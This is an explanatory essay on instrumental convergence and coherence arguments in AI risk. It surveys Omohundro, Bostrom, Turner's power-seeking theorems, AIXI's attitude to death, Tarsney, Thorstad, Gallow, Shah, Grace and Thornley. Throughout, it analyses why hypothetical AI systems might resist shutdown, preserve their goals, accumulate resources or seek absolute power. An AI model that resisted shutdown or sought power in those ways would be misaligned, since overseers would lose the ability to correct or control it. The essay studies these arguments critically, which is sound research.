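Hay's device takes over printing works, although its only objective is to collect stamps. A coin-collecting device built to the same design would probably go after mints and metal refineries, and both devices would need electricity, computers and a year without interruptions. If many different goals make the same means useful, we can predict something about a machine without knowing its goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. It matters because nobody plans to build a stamp maximiser, and if only silly goals were dangerous, builders could choose sensible ones.

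Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine whose goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. Although that goal is respectable, the machine might turn the planet and everyone on it into computers to work on the proof.

### The means on the list

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives" that he expected to find in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He used the word to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, whether or not the system feels any urge.

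Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in the same 2012 paper as the orthogonality thesis. He claims that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even if orthogonality means we can't infer a machine's final goal from its intelligence, instrumental convergence would still let us predict some of its behaviour.

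Omohundro and Bostrom list much the same means. The reasons for them are simple, and each has exceptions.

| Means | Why it helps | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | A machine that is off can do nothing more for its goal | The goal needs no further work, or a replacement would do the work better |
| Keeping the same goal | A later version with a different goal would work towards that instead | Someone offers enough for the change, as in Häggström's paperclip example |
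| Better reasoning and more information | Better predictions lead to better choices | The deadline arrives before the improvement pays off |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Existing tools are enough for the task |
| Energy, money, computers and other resources | Almost any project can use them | Getting them costs more than they would add |

Russell's example for the top row is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The robot has a reason to preserve itself even if its only objective is to fetch the coffee.

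The exceptions show that "a wide range of goals" needs a more precise definition. Few people dispute that money is useful for many purposes, but it is much less obvious what share of all possible goals would make a machine resist being switched off, or how to count goals at all. Several researchers have tried to answer these questions mathematically.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

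Suppose an agent has two choices. It can let its operators switch it off, which leads to a single outcome. Or it can stay on and then pick any one of $n$ other outcomes. We know nothing about its objective, so we treat the scores of all $n+1$ outcomes as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to get the highest score. Staying on is best unless the highest score happens to go to "off":

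$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If every option is equally likely to be the best one for a system's objective, the chance that the best option is something other than "off" is 50% with one alternative, 75% with three, and 99% with 99. The calculation doesn't assume any fear of death.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved much more general results of this kind for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They take any set of scores and consider every way of assigning them to the outcomes, so they don't need to assume independent draws. Suppose there are three outcomes besides "off", and the scores are 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them. "Off" gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues say that an action is better for "most" reward functions if, for any set of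 scores, at least as many assignments favour the action as favour its rival.

The proof pairs each assignment of scores that makes "off" strictly best with one that makes staying on strictly best, by swapping the score of "off" with that of some outcome A. Staying on is also best when one of the other outcomes, B or C, has the highest score, so it is best under more assignments than "off" is.

Turner and colleagues also define power. Roughly, the power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions $R$ that it might have:

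$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best achievable value from state $s$ under reward function $R$ with discount factor $\gamma$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over its current state, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the "off" state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can go to either of two places and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three such places, the power is 3/4.

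Suppose an agent can go left or right, and going right leaves open a copy of every future that going left does, perhaps with different states, plus others. Under certain conditions on how the paths connect, going right tends to give more power and to be optimal. For agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run, Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies tend to avoid any single state that the agent can never leave. Programmers often represent shutdown as such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state. If we keep the rules of movement but replace the scoring with another reward function, staying alive is usually still best, because a living player can reach thousands of other situations.

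These theorems assume an environment with finitely many states, rewards that depend on the state, and an agent that can see which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. They also require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, a condition that irregular environments may not meet. The long-run result predicts where an agent will end up, but not its route. For example, a robot will tend not to stand forever on one particular spot in a room, but it may well walk across that spot.

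The route to a more powerful state is also not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The route to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of the uniformly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, so it depends on how much an agent gains from extra options as well as how often it gains.

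Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Policies learned in training are rarely optimal, and designers try to specify good rewards instead of picking them at random. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers many decision procedures that aren't optimal, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to learned policies insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

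### Why AIXI's rewards decide whether it avoids death

In the count above, the score for "off" is drawn from the same distribution as every other outcome's score. AIXI gives "off" a fixed score, which can reverse the conclusion.

AIXI predicts its next input by adding up the predictions of many programs, some of which stop producing output. The probabilities of all its possible next inputs can therefore add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more inputs and takes no more actions. They prove that a value-maximising agent will behave exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. The reward is 0 because inputs that never arrive add nothing to the expected total, so no designer has to choose it.

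Dying is worth 0, and whether that is good or bad depends on the other rewards. In the earlier example of the safe and risky actions, a reward of 1 at every step was worth 1 in total, so an agent with those rewards stays alive. If we subtract 2 from every reward, each step brings −1 and staying alive is worth −1 in total. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent will take any action that is certain to kill it.

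This is surprising because adding a constant to all rewards in such a framework usually doesn't change which option is best, as every option gains or loses the same amount. Here the constant doesn't apply once the agent is dead. If the designer adds an explicit death state and lowers its reward to −2 as well, staying alive becomes the better choice again.

Martin and colleagues prove, for a version of AIXI that already knows how its environment works, that the agent avoids actions leading to certain immediate death if all rewards are zero or above and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, they prove that it seeks such actions. A drive to survive therefore doesn't follow from intelligence and maximisation alone. In the simple case with $n$ alternatives, if "off" always scores 0 and everything else scores below 0, the probability that staying on is best is zero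 rather than $n/(n+1)$.

AIXI has to learn about its environment from experience, and death is hard to learn about that way. Suppose it starts with equal weight on two hypotheses that make the same predictions, except that one includes a 10% chance of death at every step. If it survives 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis falls to about 0.12 times that of the safe one, and after 50 steps to about 0.005 times. This happens even if the dangerous hypothesis is true, because the agent can't observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually takes goes to zero in the long run. But it may continue to predict that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it never jumps.

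They tentatively suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, because a system that became capable enough to end itself would do so instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal system would be a safety risk in its own right. For example, it might have a reason to attack anyone who could switch it back on. The result also depends on reading the missing probability as death, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as an interpretation.

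### Power in a decision tree

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a version of instrumental convergence that depends less on a particular kind of environment or reward. He uses decision trees. At some points in a tree the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice point, so each strategy produces a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the outcomes. Tarsney represents what an agent can do from a given position as the set of lotteries available there.

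The agent maximises expected utility, but we don't know its utility function. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing the function at random from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely a function is, so that no outcome is favoured in advance. Every region of possible utility functions must have nonzero probability. Functions that give every outcome the same utility must have probability zero, since a system with such a function has no goals. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or uniformly distributed.

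He then distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between a position that ranks higher on some measure and one that ranks lower. The measure is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. For each grade, the condition must hold for every way of drawing utility functions that meets the three conditions.

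Tarsney tests four definitions of having more power.

| Definition | What the stronger position offers | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that the weaker position offers, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery that the weaker position offers, with room to adjust each of them in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, but after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
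| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, but after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

Inclusion is strictly convergent because having more lotteries to choose from never makes the best one worse, and for some utility functions makes it better. With interiority, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains from being in the stronger position, because it can take the best lottery from the weaker position and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

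Permuted inclusion is not strictly convergent, because the extra options may not make an agent more likely to choose the path that offers them. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power in this sense. But an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't change the odds that the agent goes down.

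Several of the means on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists fit these definitions after some idealisation. A dead agent has only one lottery available, the one that results if it does nothing. A living agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it has learned. General-purpose resources come close to interiority, since they make an agent somewhat more effective whatever it wants.

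An agent may also accept risk to gain power. Suppose the best lottery available to it is worth 0.5 in its present position and 0.9 in a more powerful one. An attempt to reach the more powerful position fails with probability $p$, and failure leads to an outcome worth 0. The attempt is worth $0.9(1-p)$, so a maximiser will make it whenever $p$ is below about 44%. If the more powerful position offers interiority, every agent with preferences will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

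J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, had warned that this kind of result can be trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, and saying so tells us nothing new. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they don't refer to any particular agent's ends. He is more concerned that, in real choices, one set of lotteries rarely contains the other, because almost every action closes off some options that another would leave open.

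### Why power can't rank every choice

A measure that ranks every pair of positions, such as a number for how much power each one gives, would not fix this. Tarsney proves that no such measure can be convergent, even in the weak sense. His proof compares two kinds of power. With a veto, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the others become equally likely. With a boost, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If there are four outcomes, a veto leaves three with a probability of 1/3 each, while a boost gives one a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

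| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the other three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the other three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent will almost certainly choose the veto if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations are compatible with Tarsney's three conditions, because each can include every other kind of utility function with a tiny probability. Any ranking of the two options, including a tie, will therefore make a wrong prediction for at least one population. To predict the choice, we need to know something about the agents' goals.

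The problem shrinks when one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the table, absolute power would be worth 1 to both agents, and no option is worth more to either. The argument also covers near-absolute power, which is nearly as attractive because expected utilities change gradually as the available lotteries change.

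But the easy-to-please agent already gets 1 from the veto, so it would give up nothing to get absolute power. Tarsney makes the same point more generally: most maximisers will find absolute power tempting unless they can expect to do very well without it or seeking it would require very large sacrifices. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts the behaviour of an AI with a good chance of taking complete control better than that of an AI among many powerful rivals. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power, and trying for it often means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

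In Tarsney's sense, one agent can also have power without anyone else having less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, though Tarsney leaves the exact conditions open.

### From useful means to catastrophe

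Even when power is useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek it, let alone seek enough of it to ruin humanity. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
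- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad argues that nobody has established Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that only this claim can support a conclusion about catastrophe, such as the one in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

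How far the example generalises depends on the kind of agent. A strict maximiser whose only goal is stamps would rob the bank if doing so led to more stamps than any alternative. Thorstad stipulates that the robber gets away with it, which removes the usual practical reason for restraint. For this agent, Goal Realization comes close to implying Goal Pursuit but does not guarantee it, because robbing a bank might produce more stamps than doing nothing but fewer than running a legal business.

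An agent with several goals can behave as Thorstad does. Suppose its objective is the money it gains minus a penalty of 500 for the harm a robbery causes. It will turn down a haul of 100, but it is still a maximiser and will accept a haul of 1,000. The second goal rules out only robberies that gain less than 500. If the agent instead values the square root of the money, so that each additional unit matters less, the haul would have to exceed 250,000. An objective could also give the lowest possible score to any history that contains a robbery, in which case no amount of money would be enough.

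Having several goals also protects only what those goals cover. An agent that cares about stamps, coins and antique maps has three goals, none of which gives it a reason to spare the bank's customers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about what happens to attributes that an objective omits applies to objectives with many parts. Thorstad's example works because his other goals happen to include the interests of the people he would rob. It refutes the idea that every agent will pursue whatever is useful to it, but it doesn't show that Hay's device is any safer.

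Thorstad names two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent treats the disempowerment of humans as far less bad than it is. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount outweighs the badness of disempowering humans, as the haul of 1,000 outweighed the penalty. Misalignment can be much milder. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it wouldn't have a reason to take over the world.

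### Are random goals a good guide to real ones?

Gallow questions how much random goals can show. He accepts that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards some choices, including those that keep its options open, but the bias may be slight. In a more general version of the earlier example, one action lets the agent pick from $n$ outcomes and the other from $m$ different ones, with all the scores drawn independently from the same distribution. The probability that the first action is best is $n/(n+m)$. This is 99% for 99 outcomes against one, but about 53% for 1,000 against 900.

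Gallow also doubts that a preference for open options would lead an agent to disempower people. As Thorstad reports the argument, getting rid of people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent biased towards preserving its options needn't be biased towards making them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that, without more substantive assumptions about what an agent wants, we can't show that it will seek power in a worrying sense.

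Thorstad attacks the counting method itself. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and it can only perform harmless internal tasks there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the simpler formula, 99 outcomes outside and 9,900 inside would give a 99% chance that Dreamland is best.

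Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They can accept the result, but then the problem has an easy technical solution. Or they can object that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and give them similar values. That is plausible, but it abandons the assumption that each state's score is as free to vary as any other's, which the argument about shutdown also relied on.

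A defender can still give a reason to treat Dreamland as a single outcome. Goals about stamps, diseases or profits concern the world outside the machine, which is the same however many sheep the machine counts. So it is again plausible that systems with such goals would avoid shutdown. But the argument now depends on a claim about what goals real systems will have, rather than on a count of all possible reward functions.

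Thorstad's other objection is that we can't predict how an actual agent will behave by reshuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives us someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshuffled versions that favour a crime, but hardly increases the chance that he will commit one. A superintelligent system with a reasonable capacity for moral learning might be similarly unlikely to end up with reshuffled values.

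The number of bad options matters more when errors in an objective are independent than when they share a source. Suppose a designer wants "off" to score highest when the operators press the button, and there are 100 other outcomes. If each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly scoring above "off", the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A small error rate for each outcome then makes failure likely, even though nobody drew the objective at random. If the errors all have the same source, the chance could stay close to 1%. Someone who understands why robbing the old lady is wrong will reject blackmail and murder for much the same reasons, so any mistakes Thorstad made in judging crimes wouldn't be independent. If training has adjusted an objective case by case, its errors might be closer to independent.

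Thorstad cites language models as evidence that AI systems can understand such reasons. Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he already considered far from the best available. It proposed sensible research strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. The answer is evidence against the idea that capable systems must take instructions absurdly literally, but it shows only that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it. Müller and Cannon's superintelligent Go player could give the same answer and still act only to win at Go.

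## Does rationality require a capable system to maximise an objective?

Tarsney's theorems and Hay's story both start from a machine that maximises something. Several writers on AI risk hoped to derive that starting point from rationality. They argued that an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. A very capable system would avoid such losses, so it would behave as an expected-utility maximiser no matter how its builders designed it. If this coherence argument works, the loop describes every sufficiently advanced AI.

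### Losing money in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers a red stamp to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one. It will pay a penny to swap any stamp for one it prefers. It starts with the green stamp and £1, and a dealer offers it three trades.

| Trade | Stamp afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Green | £1.00 |
| Pays 1p to swap green for blue | Blue | 99p |
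| Pays 1p to swap blue for red | Red | 98p |
| Pays 1p to swap red for green | Green | 97p |

The agent now has the stamp it began with and 3p less, although it preferred each trade to keeping what it had. After 33 rounds it has 1p left. This kind of repeated loss is called a money pump. The agent's strategy is *dominated*, because another available strategy (refusing every trade) would have left it better off in one respect it cares about and worse off in none.

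No utility function fits these preferences, because red would have to score higher than blue, blue higher than green, and green higher than red. Proponents of the coherence argument hope that any agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function is exposed to a loss of this kind.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit a utility function. They considered choices between lotteries. Write $X \succeq Y$ if the agent likes lottery $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ if it likes $X$ strictly more. The lottery $pX + (1-p)Z$ gives $X$ with probability $p$ and $Z$ otherwise, where $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem has four axioms:

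- Completeness: for any $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$. The agent with the three stamps violates this.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and $p$. Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which is better.
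- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function $U$ on outcomes such that

$$X \succeq Y \iff \mathbb{E}[U(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[U(Y)]$$

Suppose a collector prefers a rare stamp to a common one, and a common one to nothing. We can set $U(\text{rare}) = 1$ and $U(\text{nothing}) = 0$. Under the axioms, there is some gamble between the rare stamp and nothing that the collector likes exactly as much as a common stamp for certain. If that gamble gives a 30% chance of the rare stamp, then $U(\text{common}) = 0.3$. Independence lets us use the same gamble to value a coin flip between the common stamp and nothing. Replacing the common stamp with the gamble makes the flip as good as a 15% chance of the rare stamp, which matches the flip's expected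 utility of $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. In the same way, the three utilities determine the collector's choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over these outcomes.

The collector doesn't have to calculate anything, and the theorem puts no limit on what the outcomes are.

People often violate the axioms. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer \$1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from both options, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the certain \$1 million to prefer the 11% chance of \$1 million too.

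### From avoiding losses to maximising

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who posts online as EJT, sets out the coherence argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) before criticising it. He traces it to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, and Yudkowsky later developed it. With the conclusion about danger added, it runs:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
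2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.
4. Such maximisers are likely to pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

People usually support the second step by comparing the system with humans. If people could see that a superintelligent system was wasting resources by going in a circle, the system could see it too. It might leave a flaw alone because fixing it would take more resources than it saved, but then people shouldn't expect to find a way to exploit it. Yudkowsky accordingly predicts only that we won't be able to name in advance a particular incoherence that the system will show, not that it will be perfectly coherent.

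### The twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to the move from step 3 to step 4. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he takes any policy $\pi$ whatsoever and defines a utility function on histories $h$ and actions $a$:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(h) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 1 at every step. Over 1,000 steps it scores 1,000, and it loses at least a point if it ever departs from $\pi$. The policy therefore maximises this function.

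A robot that just twitches counts as an expected-utility maximiser, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", or one that follows a table somebody filled in at random. If every possible behaviour counts as maximising, knowing that a superintelligent system will maximise expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do.

Even the stamp dealer's victim maximises an objective, because its trades maximise a function that gives a point for each swap it actually makes. By that function, it has lost nothing. We can call it a victim only if we assume that it cares about stamps and pennies and has no special wish for this exact sequence of trades. The money pump argument depends on that assumption, which the axioms don't provide.

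Shah still thinks the theorem can help anyone with probabilistic beliefs and consistent preferences choose between gambles. It also rules out more behaviour when the outcomes are states of the world at a single time, because an agent then can't value how it reaches a state for its own sake. But an AI need not have preferences only about such states, and those preferences leave out things people care about.

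The same construction weakens the warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and wrongly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The result of this small error is a sore toe. Catastrophe becomes plausible when the function is wrong about something broad, as when King Midas's wish left out food. Functions with errors like that are a small and special part of all possible utility functions.

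Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no influence on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about what people want from machines, so the argument for danger no longer rests on the mathematics of rational choice. He also expects a system that explicitly stores and maximises a utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

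### Agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, accepted Shah's central point but thought he had attacked a claim that Yudkowsky never made. On her reading, Yudkowsky assumes an agent that pursues goals and argues that expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. The twitching robot is then irrelevant, because it has no goals. Kosoy conceded that this conclusion is also weak, because it implies very little about behaviour without restrictions on the utility function. She took this as a reason to look for better assumptions than those of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

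Shah's later comments are close to this. He thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, and says the theorem describes how such a system should reason. But he rejects the inference that a system must have goals because it is intelligent.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends more of the original argument. She grants that any outward behaviour can be reconciled with coherent preferences. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home need not have fallen for a money pump, because she may have wanted the trip. But Grace thinks Shah's objection treats a question of probability as one of logic, since coherence could make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible.

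She also argues that coherence depends on what is inside the system. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at \$5 a week. It then upgrades to a \$7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts \$1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying \$6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. A sufficiently odd utility function would make this sequence ideal. But suppose the program actually contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, and has a reason to change.

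Grace describes three ways the pressure towards coherence could act. The agent could correct its own preferences, its designers or a selection process could correct them, or it could lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects the changes to be small. An agent that sometimes trades 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes trades a red one for 10 blue balls loses five blue balls each time it does both. It will probably settle on a price of about 12, and is unlikely to start caring strongly about one particular sequence of trades. The corrected agent resembles the old one but wastes less, so it pursues its goals more effectively. Grace therefore thinks there is pressure on systems with weak goals to develop stronger ones.

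She is careful not to overstate the force. Hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't made people's choices coherent in the Allais paradox, and the force may not act on a system with nothing like preferences. In the discussion that followed, she and Shah largely agreed. He accepted that an agent that weakly has goals could become one that strongly has them, and she accepted that the force probably disappears for systems with no goals.

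Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought that Grace had repaired the wrong part of the argument, and that it still needed to explain what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent maximiser. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but she describes them as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. That is a description of behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies. Ngo said he didn't know what her claim meant, and doubted that anyone else did.

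Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character. One can prove theorems about health points, and they have an obvious connection with real health, but people don't have a number in them that drops to zero when they die. A commenter answered that a theory of health points would still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed about triage, but said that a doctor who designed an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible would go badly wrong. A liver designer has to know about cells and tissues, and someone designing an AI similarly has to know about its concepts and desires.

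Ngo's objection is weaker when we can read a system's preferences directly. If the gym program stores its prices in a table, we can find the inconsistent entries without guessing from its purchases. We usually can't do this for a large neural network, so Grace's argument depends on finding something in the network that works like a preference.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley argues that none of the half a dozen theorems cited in support of the coherence argument's first step establishes it. Dominated strategies don't appear in Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. They do appear in the complete class theorem, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Some philosophers defend the axioms with money-pump arguments, but these rely on further assumptions that could be false.

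He concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent collects stamps and coins but has no exchange rate between them. It prefers one bundle to another only if the first has more of one item and no fewer of the other. Let $A$ be ten stamps, $A^-$ nine stamps and $B$ six coins. The agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$, but has no preference between $A$ and $B$, or between $B$ and $A^-$.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two piles of ten-dollar bills would switch to whichever pile gained an eleventh. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg may not make someone prefer it. He calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the function would have to give the album ($B$) the same utility as both the egg with the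 dollar ($A$) and the egg without it ($A^-$). Then $U(A) = U(A^-)$, yet the agent prefers $A$ to $A^-$.

This agent can also avoid a money pump by following a simple policy from Thornley, which is never to take anything it likes strictly less than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it starts with ten stamps, and a dealer offers six coins for them, then nine stamps for the coins. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it could accept both and lose a stamp for nothing. Under Thornley's policy, once it has swapped ten stamps for the coins, it refuses the nine. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it didn't prefer nine stamps to six coins.

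Thornley argues that the policy protects against every money pump for completeness and never makes the agent act against its preferences. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from its later choices. A commenter found a case that required an amendment. Suppose the agent turns down five stamps for a coin flip between 20 and none, and gets none. If someone then offers it four stamps, the original policy requires it to refuse, because it turned down five. Thornley therefore limited the policy to situations where the agent has learned nothing new since its earlier choice.

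John Wentworth had suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. In the example above, it would then keep its ten stamps. But if the second offer were *eleven* stamps for the coins, the agent would miss an extra stamp, because it would already have refused the coins. An agent can avoid both mistakes by comparing whole plans at the start and rejecting any plan whose result it likes less than another's.

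One opponent proposed completing the theorem by swapping incomparable goods in whichever direction would keep a money pump going, since the agent would have no reason to object, but Thornley's policy gives it a reason. Another, Yudkowsky, argued that what matters is whether an agent is dominated, not whether anyone can represent it with a utility function. This doesn't refute Thornley's example, because the agent with the coins has no utility function and still doesn't end up with less than it could have had.

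Charlie Steiner gave a subtler answer. An agent that sticks to its past choices will, from the outside, increasingly look as if it had complete preferences. Once it has chosen six coins over ten stamps, it must act as if it preferred six coins to nine stamps. Thornley agreed that after a wide enough variety of choices its behaviour would look complete, but said that this might take a very long time or never happen. Until then, the agent may behave quite differently from a maximiser. (He has since proposed gaps of this kind as a way to build systems that don't resist shutdown.)

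Thornley conceded more about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but has a gap between $A$ and $C$. It may pick $C$ over $A$, then pay a penny to swap $C$ for $B$ and another to swap $B$ for $A$, which leaves it two pennies worse off than if it had picked $A$ at the start. An agent that foresaw these trades would pick $A$ at the start. Thornley came to doubt that we should assume agents have this much foresight, and allowed that advanced systems may have transitive preferences after all. He also thought a commenter could well be right that maximisers are a simple, natural kind of agent that developers would tend to arrive at anyway. He was mainly arguing against the idea that an agent with gaps would later have to close them.

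### When coherence isn't worth the cost

The philosopher Adam Bales divides the argument into three claims, which Riley Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximisers will do. Bales thinks all three are false.

Against the second claim, he points out that nobody has found a way to force a sure loss on agents that violate continuity. For example, a machine might collect stamps but rank avoiding a human death above any number of them. It would give up a stamp to remove a 10% risk of a death, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. Many people would find the second trade excessive, but the machine gets something it values each time, so no one has exploited it.

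The claim that AI will avoid exploitation is also weak, because having coherent preferences may bring a system little benefit. A weakness does no harm if nobody is in a position to exploit it, and even a perfectly coherent system can be exploited through fraud, superior knowledge or brute force. Keeping a vast set of preferences consistent also takes computation that the system could use for something else.

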